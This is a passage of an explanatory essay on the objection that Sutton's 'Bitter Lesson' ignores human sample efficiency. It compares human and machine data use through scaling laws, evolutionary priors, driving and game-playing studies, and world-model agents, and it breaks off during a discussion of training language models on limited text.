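# The objection that Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" ignores how little data humans need to learn

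## What Sutton's essay says and what its critics said

*The Bitter Lesson* is a short essay on the history of artificial intelligence (AI) that Richard Sutton published on 13 March 2019. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that methods that exploit growing amounts of computation have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem.

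Within a week, critics objected that people learn from far less data than machines do. Many of these critics regard that ability as central to intelligence. If they are right, an account of AI progress based only on computation is missing something essential.

### The argument

Sutton's argument starts from the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He treats this as a generalised form of Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years). Most AI researchers, he writes, have worked as if the computing power available to them would stay constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and the programs best able to use it pull ahead.

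His evidence comes from four fields. In chess, most researchers wanted programs that captured human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, examining enormous numbers of possible continuations on special hardware. Go followed about twenty years later. Researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game to reduce the amount of search needed, but search at scale made that work irrelevant, "or worse". The Go programs also learned by self-play, using the results of games against themselves to learn how good a position is.

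In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract; others used statistical methods that did much more calculation, and the statistical methods won. Deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers, has since relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. Computer vision has a similar history. Early programs looked for edges or other features that researchers had chosen by hand, whereas modern networks have only convolution, which lets them detect the same pattern anywhere in a picture, and a few related invariances built in.

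Sutton sees the same sequence throughout. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps at once and pleases them. Later it stops helping and even holds the field back, until a rival approach that scales up search or learning breaks through. He thinks knowledge and computation conflict in practice, though not in principle ("These two need not run counter to each other"), partly because time spent on one is taken from the other and people grow attached to what they have invested in. Hand-built knowledge also complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

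Sutton recommends general methods that keep improving as computation grows, and he names just two, search and learning. He thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so he wants researchers to stop trying to write them down and to build in only the "meta-methods" that can find them. He writes, "We want AI agents that can discover like we can," which makes human learning the goal, though he rules out copying what people have already learned.

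### Training data in the essay

The critics' complaint is about sample efficiency, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Computational efficiency instead concerns how much calculation the learner uses to reach that level. Suppose program A learns a game from a million matches, with one second of calculation on each, while program B reaches the same strength from a thousand matches, with an hour of calculation on each. B is a thousand times more sample-efficient but uses more than three times as much computation.

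Sutton's essay does not discuss sample efficiency, and the word "data" does not occur in it. It mentions training data once, in the passage on speech, where Sutton credits the dramatic improvement to less human knowledge and more computation, "together with learning on huge training sets". He does not say how large the sets were or ask whether the method's use of them is a strength or a drawback.

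Sutton does leave this out, but he does not claim that data take no effort to obtain, and the omission matters more in some cases than in others. The 1997 chess machine learned very little, as Sutton notes, so it needed hardly any training data. A Go program that learns by self-play makes its own data, so it can always get more games to learn from by using more computation. Only speech and vision depended on recordings and pictures that somebody had to collect. Half of Sutton's evidence therefore comes from settings where computation could supply whatever data were needed. Extending the lesson to settings where examples are scarce requires a further argument, which Sutton did not give in 2019.

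### Three claims under one name

Sutton argues that researchers should prefer methods that improve with computation, and should not build their own knowledge of a domain into their programs. Many readers now take the essay's title as shorthand for the view that the way forward is to enlarge today's large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. The essay does not mention LLMs. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a study of efficient network design, attributes the popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need" to a misinterpretation, and leaves open whether Sutton or his readers were at fault.

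Anna Rogers, who works on natural language processing, makes a similar distinction in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post for the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR. What she calls the soft reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. The hard reading is that scale is all you need. She doubts that many researchers in her field are seriously committed to the hard reading, because LLMs have so many faults that nobody knows how to fix.

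Rogers also argues that LLMs may not support even the soft version. Sutton warned against relying on researchers' knowledge of the domain, but he didn't discuss the knowledge in the training material, which for a language model is writing by people. Rogers thinks readers were wrong to carry over the analogy with chess and Go. A game program can generate unlimited experience of any part of the game, all of it equally reliable, whereas somebody has to write a text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. In her view, text generated by another model has the same problem because that model drew on the same human sources. She compares the current habit of choosing training data to suit particular benchmarks with the old practice of writing rules by hand. Engineers once wrote hundreds of patterns, and now they sample hundreds of examples of each pattern.

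The data objection is stronger against the plan to enlarge language models than against the preference for methods that improve with computation. The stock of human writing is finite, and a learner that needs vastly more of it than a person does will exhaust it sooner. The objection counts against the preference for computation only if more computation cannot reduce the amount of data a learner needs. A method that used a hundred times more computation to learn from a hundredth of the data would satisfy Sutton and also answer the objection.

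The advice not to build knowledge in is harder to assess. The critic has to show both that people learn fast because evolution gave them a prior (whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing any data about it) and that machines can get an equivalent only from programmers. The first claim may well be true, but the second does not follow from it, since a search or a learning process might find the equivalent.

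### The critics

The roboticist Rodney Brooks was the first to raise the objection, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), posted on 19 March, six days after Sutton's essay. He gives six reasons for thinking Sutton wrong, and the fourth is the data objection in its plainest form: "Massive data sets are not at all what humans need to learn things". Brooks concludes that something is missing, because a data set may hold billions of examples where a person needs a handful.

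He then writes that only very large companies can afford to train the biggest networks, which puts AI out of reach of individuals and even large university departments. This is a fair worry, but it concerns computation rather than data, and fixing one problem can make the other worse. Program B in the example above would address his complaint about data but increase the cost.

Most of Brooks's reply makes a different argument, that AI still relies on human knowledge but in different places. People designed convolution into image networks, and making a network learn it from scratch would be many times more expensive. Sutton and Brooks disagree less on this example than they seem to, since Sutton had already granted that modern vision systems keep convolution. Brooks's stronger example is colour constancy, the human ability to see an object's colour as the same in different light. One network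 for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks writes that no person would do that, because people know that stop signs are red. Tens of millions of training images had not taught the network to recover an object's colour from its pixels. Anyone who assembled and labelled a data set big enough to do so would be building in knowledge just as surely as a programmer who wrote a colour-constancy stage. Rogers later said much the same about text.

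A reader commented under Brooks's post that people take about 10,000 hours to master a skill, which makes human learning look less efficient. The reply was that expertise takes 10,000 hours, but children pick up many concepts in a few seconds. Both are right, and the claim that people learn from little data applies much better to a child learning a new word than to someone training as a concert pianist.

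Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, quoted Sutton's essay at length in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). The paper calls deep learning "data hungry", along with "shallow" and "brittle", but Marcus objects to Sutton's argument because its examples (games, object classification, speech recognition) come from closed-ended domains, while common sense is open-ended. For example, the Apollo 13 astronauts had to improvise an air filter aboard a damaged spacecraft before their air became unbreathable, and a program would have had no earlier attempts to learn from. Marcus also tested GPT-2, the language model of the day, with a sentence about clothes left at the dry cleaner's. When asked where the clothes were, it answered "at my mom's house".

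One of Marcus's demonstrations shows how the two complaints differ. He describes a simple neural network that learns to copy binary numbers from examples that all end in 0. A person sees the rule after four examples and copies 0011 correctly, but the network outputs 0010 because the last digit has always been 0. A million more even numbers would not help, because the network fails to carry a rule beyond the kind of case it has met. Fixing that would require a different kind of example or a different kind of learner. Sample efficiency and this sort of generalisation often go together in people, which may be why critics tend to mention them together.

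Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, bases his argument on perception. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, he rejects the view that the field already has the right paradigm and only needs to scale it up. He wants systems to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next, including the results of the system's own actions. He argues that predicting every pixel of a video does not work because most of the detail is unpredictable. Instead, the system should learn an abstract description that omits the unpredictable detail, and predict how that description will change. His example from nature is an infant of about eight months in a high chair, who learns that everything falls by throwing toys on the floor one after another.

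LeCun also discusses sample efficiency directly in a paper with Dupoux and Malik (2026), *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They write that AI still cannot learn as humans do, and they call learning from action "notoriously sample-inefficient" because it can take huge numbers of trials to master a simple task. That criticism applies more to reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, than to language models. The three authors propose combining learning from action with learning from observation, so that a system already has useful descriptions and predictions of the world when it starts to act. They would set the system's starting state through an outer optimisation process modelled on evolution. A prior that arises this way would depend little on hand-coded knowledge of a domain, so Sutton's 2019 argument is no reason to object to it.

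Discussions of the essay often list LeCun among its critics, along with François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles and defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Neither seems to have published an objection to the essay itself. They are listed because of their wider views. In Chollet's case, this is the view, reported by The Decoder, that scaling up pretraining (the first and largest stage of a model's training) does not by itself produce flexible intelligence. Marcus's 2020 paper quotes Chollet on "data-hungry" systems a few pages before it quotes Sutton, but Marcus, not Chollet, connected the two.

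### Sutton's later position

Sutton does not defend language models against these critics. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he said that such models mimic people without having goals of their own or learning from what happens to them. On whether they are a case of the bitter lesson, he answered both ways. They use massive computation, but they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, in which case LLMs would be superseded as hand-coded chess knowledge was.

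Patel defended LLMs, arguing that imitating human text gives a model a reasonable prior, so that it gets some answers right when it later begins to learn from trial and error and can build on those. He pointed to the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics resembles planning with known rules, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience. He conceded that starting from an LLM is not a bad idea in principle, but said it has "always turned out to be bad" because people get locked into the approach that uses human knowledge. He admitted that this explanation was speculation. His argument generalises from past episodes, and he puts limited weight on the pattern. Later in the interview he called the bitter lesson an empirical observation about one period of history, which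 need not hold for the next seventy years.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, to build agents that keep learning from experience. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he recalled a recent attempt to restate the lesson in 26 words: do not be distracted by human knowledge, and focus on methods, such as search and learning, that scale with computation. One of the hosts suggested that he meant scaling with computation "rather than scaling with data", but Sutton replaced "data" with "human input".

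The correction matters for the objection because it shows that Sutton objects to relying on people to supply data, not to large amounts of data as such. He and Javed dismiss synthetic data, which programs generate for training, partly for the same reason, since someone must still decide which synthetic data are any good. They also argue that any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. In the same conversation with Sequoia Capital, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", a gentler position than most readers take from the essay. The founders' long-term target is a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) that runs on 20 watts, the same figure Brooks had given for the human brain when he argued that Sutton's approach was wasteful. Javed concedes that current technology cannot achieve this.

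Sutton again called LLMs both an example of the lesson and a counterexample to it in a lecture at MIT on 13 May 2026, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He presented a design called OaK ("options and knowledge"), in which an agent sets itself small problems and learns what its actions lead to, much as a baby does with a string and a few toys. The design depends on networks that can keep learning without losing what they already know, and The Tech quotes him as saying, "We don't have it yet."

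Sutton also accepts much of the diagnosis behind the data objection. Learning from few examples requires that each one improve behaviour in many other situations, and he told Patel that the field has no methods that do this well. He said that where deep learning does generalise, researchers have fiddled with it until it did. He wants better algorithms to do this instead, whereas Marcus would build in more from the start. Marcus welcomed the interview, writing that Sutton "sounds exactly like me". He describes their remaining difference in similar terms, saying that he gives more weight to innate constraints and to hybrids of neural networks with symbolic reasoning, while Sutton gives more to reinforcement learning.

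Sutton and the critics may also mean different things by "data". Patel asked him how a person could learn everything a new job requires from a signal as sparse as reward. Sutton answered that reward is a small part of what people take in, and that they learn from all their sensations: "We learn from all the data." On that view, a child who learns a word after hearing it twice has already had years of sights, sounds and movements to learn from.

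## How much data people and machines use

Critics of the bitter lesson usually say that people need far less data than machines, without giving a figure. Patel gave one in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. (A token, the unit of text a language model reads, is about three quarters of an English word.) He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a million-fold.

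### The language estimate

Patel's human figure is reasonable. Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words at 2,000 words an hour. That is 280 million tokens, but the error from counting words as tokens is small compared with the uncertainty about how much data the machines use.

Ten trillion tokens divided by 200 million is 50,000. To reach a million to one, a model would have to train on 200 trillion tokens, so "a million-fold" describes only the upper part of Patel's range. The leading American companies do not publish their totals, and the totals other developers have published are below 200 trillion. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model from the Korean company Upstage on about 12 trillion tokens, or 60,000 times as many as Patel's person. The full total is higher because the model started with weights from its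 predecessor. Meta's Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion, the largest figure in a list of open models compiled by a critic of the AI researcher Steven Byrnes on the forum LessWrong.

People also vary in how many words they hear and read. The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that a 20-year-old who grew up hearing little speech and read little may have encountered 30 million words. One who heard a lot and read two or three books a week may have encountered 400 million. The table shows both figures in tokens beside Patel's.

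| Language a person has met by adulthood | Model trained on 12 trillion tokens | 40 trillion | 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million tokens (Frank's low estimate) | 300,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 5,000,000 to 1 |
| 200 million tokens (Patel) | 60,000 to 1 | 200,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 530 million tokens (Frank's high estimate) | 23,000 to 1 | 75,000 to 1 | 380,000 to 1 |

These ratios are all enormous, but they compare how much data people and models took in, not their sample efficiency. A leading model can discuss tax law in Portuguese and write code in dozens of programming languages, which nobody learns to do from 200 million tokens, so some of the model's extra data accounts for its wider range of skills. Frank adds that researchers tend to test models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with plenty of help. Still, he points out that a child who has heard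 very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. In 2023 he wrote that language models trained on a human-sized amount of text produced incoherent autocomplete at best.

### Sight and the other senses

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. LeCun told a Paris conference in 2026 that all the text on the internet adds up to roughly 100 terabytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he said that a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through vision alone.

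The anatomy supports him. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries around 10 bits a second. Allowing for overlap between the eyes, Byrnes's critic estimates that the two together send about 12 million bits a second. That rate gives 86 terabytes over the first four years of life, which LeCun puts at 16,000 waking hours. By the age of 12 the total is about 300 terabytes, nearly four times the raw text in a corpus of 40 trillion tokens.

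By this count the child has plenty of data, which is hard to reconcile with Brooks's claim that people do not need massive data sets. LeCun's complaint is more about the kind of data than the amount. He argues that video, though very repetitive, contains a lot of information about how the world works, most of which is missing from text. Children, he says, learn about gravity and motion from video without labels.

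Bytes are a crude measure, however, because each moment of sight is nearly identical to the last. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through the senses before adulthood, but he doesn't explain how he reached that figure. At two bytes per token, LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes would be 50 trillion tokens. There is no agreed way to convert seconds of sight into words, so once sensory data is counted, the machine could use 20,000 times as much data as the child, or the child could use modestly more than the machine. Byrnes also points out that anyone who counts a child's vision should count the images used to train the model.

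Patel's main answer is that people born blind or deaf miss a whole stream of this data and are no less intelligent. Byrnes agrees, and estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, though he had not double-checked the figure and calls the method of calculation controversial. If human intelligence came from a huge visual training set, people born blind should have much lower general ability than they do.

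That is a good argument against the importance of the volume of visual data, but a much weaker one against the importance of sensory experience in general. One per cent of 10¹⁴ bytes is 2,500 times as much as 200 million tokens of text. A blind child hears, touches things, moves about and finds out what each movement does, and this may be the most informative part of sensory experience. Blind people also inherit brains that evolved in animals that could see. Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but he gives no count, and a child who grows up among fluent signers receives language all day.

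### Evolution as pretraining

If evolution did much of the learning in advance, counting a person's data from birth leaves out most of the training. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, argued this in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), his response to Patel's interview with Sutton. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could not do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning program does. Karpathy concludes that DNA gives an animal's brain a powerful starting state, which evolution has tuned over many generations. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because AI developers cannot rerun evolution but can train models on data from the internet.

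Biologists had made the case earlier. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and owes little to clever learning. Its best example is that closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. But Zador calls humans an outlier because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal, so what a zebra can do in its first hour is weak evidence about how a person learns algebra.

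The usual reply is that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Patel made this argument to Karpathy in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, and gave the genome's size as three gigabytes. The correct figure is about 0.75 gigabytes, since the genome has about 3 billion base pairs and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to store. A file of the genome takes up three gigabytes if it uses a full byte for each letter. *Lost in translation*, a neuroscience paper, compares the genome's information to the contents of an old compact disc, and to a conservative estimate of 10¹⁴ bits for the connections in a brain, which is about 17,000 times more. A language model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's guess for the current frontier, takes up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 13,000 times the size of the genome.

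Karpathy accepted the point, saying that the weights are obviously not in the DNA and that what evolution passes on must include learning algorithms that take over after birth. In Patel's version, evolution found the procedure for learning and a lifetime supplies the knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge directly. Karpathy thinks pretraining supplies both the knowledge and the procedure, and that the knowledge may even be a hindrance.

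Still, 0.75 gigabytes could hold learning rules, the broad wiring plan of the brain, and drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity that determine what a child pays attention to. It could even hold some skills in compressed form, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) showed with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They took a network of about 600,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, and trained a second network of about 2,000 parameters, representing the genome, to generate its connections. The generated digit reader was 94% accurate before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing.

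A small genome does not rule out inborn skill, but Shuvaev and colleagues compressed their network about 300-fold, far less than a human brain would require. On a harder task, recognising objects in colour photographs, the compressed network began well ahead of one starting from scratch but then learned no faster. Inheriting a start from digit recognition slowed the learning of a new task, recognising clothes.

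People also learn quickly in fields too new for evolution to have prepared them, which is another difficulty for the evolutionary explanation. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that evolution may well explain human skill at vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, but probably not at mathematics or coding. He takes this as a sign that people "might have just better machine learning, period". The inference is plausible but not certain, because programmers may be reusing abilities that evolved for something else. If Sutskever is right, humans evolved a better way of learning, which is the sort of general method Sutton wants researchers to look for.

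### A video game without familiar cues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people depend on what they already know. The researchers built a simple platform game in which a character has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, pick up a key and reach a door. Players knew only that they should use the arrow keys to finish as fast as they could, so they had to work out the goal themselves. The researchers then changed how the game looked, but not its layout or rules, and gave each version to a new group of 120 people.

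In the original version, players took 1.8 minutes on average and died about three times. Replacing the recognisable objects with plain coloured blocks raised the average time to 4.3 minutes, and hiding those blocks among decoys, so that nothing stood out as an object, raised it to 7.7 minutes. When the researchers masked all the visual cues about objects at once, players averaged about 20 minutes and 40 deaths. They wandered almost at random, and many said that they could finish only by memorising the game. Many gave up, even though the researchers more than doubled the pay, and nobody could play for longer than 30 minutes, so the average probably understates how hard this version was.

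The researchers also checked whether the altered games were simply harder to see. They tested a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game, because none of their programs could handle the full one. Removing the meaning of objects, their distinctness, or the cues to which surfaces would bear weight did not significantly change how long the program took. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network is designed on the assumption that they do. People therefore slowed down mostly because they could no longer use their priors.

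This supports the view that people's speed at a new task depends heavily on earlier preparation, but it does not show where that preparation came from. People have to learn that keys open doors, but two-month-old infants already seem to have a primitive notion of an object, which may be inherited.

The experiment does not eliminate the human advantage either. In an earlier trial with a very simple game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 with the meaningful cues removed, while the program needed about 4 million either way. The human advantage fell from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. Those players still had other knowledge, such as that games have goals and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When Dubey and colleagues tried a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found it extremely hard to finish, even though they had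 played an earlier version hundreds of times. No experiment on adults can remove everything they know, so their remaining advantage could come from other prior knowledge or from a better learning method.

### Learning to drive

The most popular example in the debate has the same uncertainty. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel writes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He says that even after adding 16 years of experience of the physical world, this is a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

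Mileage gives a rough check on Patel's range. According to Byrnes's critic, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system. A teenager who drives for 20 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 300,000 times as far and Tesla's about 17 million times as far. If the teenager's whole waking life of about 93,000 hours is counted instead, the ratios fall to about 70 for Waymo and 3,600 for Tesla. Patel's range fits Tesla but is too high for Waymo, unless one includes the billions of miles that Waymo's software has driven in simulation.

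Even these ratios don't measure how much data the machines needed. Much of the mileage comes from carrying passengers, and the companies don't have to train on all of it. The cars must also drive more safely than a teenager who has just passed a driving test, because a company with thousands of them on the road cannot accept a beginner's high crash rate.

The critic would attribute most of the remaining difference in data to the teenager's earlier experience and the size of the car's onboard computer. Humans, he writes, "are fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run." The network that steers a Tesla has to fit into 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 32 billion parameters, and smaller networks generally need more data to perform equally well.

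Byrnes grants that comparing a person's 30 hours of driving practice with Waymo's data is unfair. But he argues that even after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in a real car, no general learning algorithm that exists today would drive like a person. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

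Nobody has done this, which is some evidence that it can't yet be done but not proof, since the attempt might be too expensive. The critic puts the chance at about 60% that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. Two years of driving is hundreds of times more practice at the wheel than a teenager has had, though it is less than the teenager's total experience of life. The critic also concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, and expects that whatever supplies them will use more computation.

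## Whether more computation can reduce the data needed

If the ideas missing from today's AI will use more computation, as Byrnes's critic expects, the data objection is much weaker against Sutton. Computation gets cheaper every year, so a learner that can use it in place of data will need less data every year. The bitter lesson would then predict gains in sample efficiency too. Defenders of scaling can add that AI developers had little reason to use text efficiently while the internet supplied plenty. Text is now becoming scarce relative to computation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the stock of web text grows by 3%.

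The argument works only if computation can replace enough data. A model that reads 60,000 times as much as a person would still read 6,000 times as much after a tenfold saving.

### Larger models

The simplest way to spend more computation is to train a larger model, and larger models do learn more from each token. The best-known measure of how much more is the Chinchilla scaling law, named after a language model from DeepMind. (A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data.) Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

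L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. E, A, B, a and b are fitted constants, and the exponents a and b determine how fast these two extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

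The formula adds the two terms, so no increase in N can make up for more than the size term. On this basis Patel argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed only about tenfold. His figure is easy to check. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a 1% increase in N costs about 1% of D. The budget is best spent when that change lowers the size term by exactly as much as it raises the data term, which happens when

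a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

At that point the size term is b/a times the data term, and the two together are (1 + b/a) times the data term. Now let N grow without limit. The size term vanishes, so the data term can grow to (1 + b/a) times its old value before the loss is back where it started. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^b, the amount of data can fall by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The 2022 paper gives a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which makes the factor 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and found that the original fit was poor, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. The fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which sets both exponents to 0.353, also gives 7.1. Patel's "about tenfold"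 therefore slightly overstates how much scaling can reduce the data needed.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the corrected formula, an infinitely large model would reach the same loss with about 190 billion tokens, which is still over 900 times Patel's figure for the language a person encounters by adulthood.

The data saving is greater for a model that starts out too small for its training data. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, but developers now train some small models on 2,000 because small models cost less to run. By the same algebra, such a model could need about 180 times less data. This supports the critic's point about the small networks in cars.

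Some defenders of scaling think that the size of the human brain also explains why people need so little data. The brain has 100 trillion or more connections. In the critic's version of the argument, evolution could add connections by using more energy, but the length of a lifetime limited the data, so the brain ended up with an enormous network and little to train it on. If one connection is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger than Patel's guess for the leading models, and by the corrected formula it would need a quarter as much data. Nobody knows how many parameters a connection is equivalent to, but even with infinitely many parameters, the formula gives only a sevenfold reduction in data.

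If brains obeyed the Chinchilla formula, their size would explain very little. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". That seems right, but it does not mean that machines must stay on the present one. The formula describes transformers, the standard design for language models, that mostly saw each piece of text once. The runs behind it, listed in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), range from 57 million to 16 billion parameters and from 245 million to 318 billion tokens. None comes close to combining 100 trillion parameters with 200 million tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that had very little data for their size, because the formula fitted them badly.

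In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta found the same weakness. The formula's errors were largest where model size and data were most out of balance. They raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power. The derivation above still holds, because equal sums still mean equal loss, but the exponents change. On their two sets of training runs, the modified formula gives a factor between 2.6 and 8.6, while the original formula, refitted to the same runs, gives one between 4 and 14. The size of the saving evidently depends on the data and the training recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for methods that raise both exponents.

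### Practice inside a learned model

Computation can also go into getting more out of each example. Reinforcement learning has taken this furthest, with agents that learn a world model and practise inside it. One of the best is EfficientZero V2, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, built to play Atari video games and control simulated robots. It has four main parts, all neural networks:

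- One turns the screen into a compact description of the situation.
- One takes that description and a possible move, and predicts the next situation and the reward.
- One proposes moves.
- One estimates how much reward will eventually follow from a situation.

Before making a move, the agent samples several candidates and tries them out in its world model instead of in the game. It drops the less promising ones and uses its remaining computation to examine the rest. Then it plays the best move in the game and uses what happens to correct the world model. It also trains the network that proposes moves to imitate the result of the search, so the next search starts from better guesses. It goes back over old recordings with its improved model to learn from the same experience again.

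Wang and colleagues gave their agent 100,000 moves in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its mean score was 2.43 and its median 1.29. In robot control, using more computation to imagine more steps per move improved the agent's performance on hard tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, with no extra real experience.

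The agent beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, but a few very large wins, such as 400 points to the human's 31 in Breakout, raised its mean score and obscured large failures. In Freeway, where the human scored about 30, it scored zero, no better than random play. In Private Eye it scored 100 against nearly 70,000, and in Seaquest about 2,000 against 42,000. Rewards in Private Eye are rare, and an agent that has hardly ever seen a reward cannot learn much by imagining one. A person can guess from the pictures what is worth trying, using the kind of knowledge that Dubey and colleagues took away from their players.

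*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, a program that learns through imagined practice. It was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples. It did so within 100 million steps, or about two months of continuous play at the game's 20 steps a second. An experienced human player needs about 20 minutes, not counting the time spent learning the game.

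Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised only inside that model, without interacting with the game during training. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, and it used a hundredth of the data that an earlier OpenAI agent had needed. Still, people had to supply all 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time play.

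Byrnes replies that imagined practice still counts as experience when an AI is compared with people. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, trained on about 40 million games against itself. Byrnes says that even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head", he would still treat the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. A person who replays a game or a conversation in their mind is barely attending to anything else, so the rehearsal is part of their lifetime's experience, not an addition to it. Counted this way, EfficientZero V2 uses much more experience than its number of real moves suggests. In robot control it generates 32 imagined states for each move, or over 3 million for every 100,000 moves.

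Byrnes's reply assumes that people cannot mentally rehearse an activity much faster than they can do it. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the brain may run simulations unconsciously and very fast. Byrnes finds that implausible, though neither offered a measurement. If Byrnes is right, imagined practice explains little of the human advantage. It would still help an engineer who has plenty of computing power but few real trials, and that is enough to support Sutton's argument.

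### Language models with limited text

Language models have no game to practise in, so researchers have looked for ways to get more from the same text. The simplest is to train on it more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on a text for up to about four passes works nearly as well as training on an equal total amount of new text.

Kim and colleagues gave their models 200 million tokens, Patel's estimate for a person, and assumed unlimited computation. With ordinary training, repeating the text too many times made the models overfit, meaning they learned the peculiarities of the training text and got worse at predicting new text. Larger models did not solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Ordinary training on a fixed text therefore cannot achieve what the Chinchilla formula predicts when N grows without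 limit.

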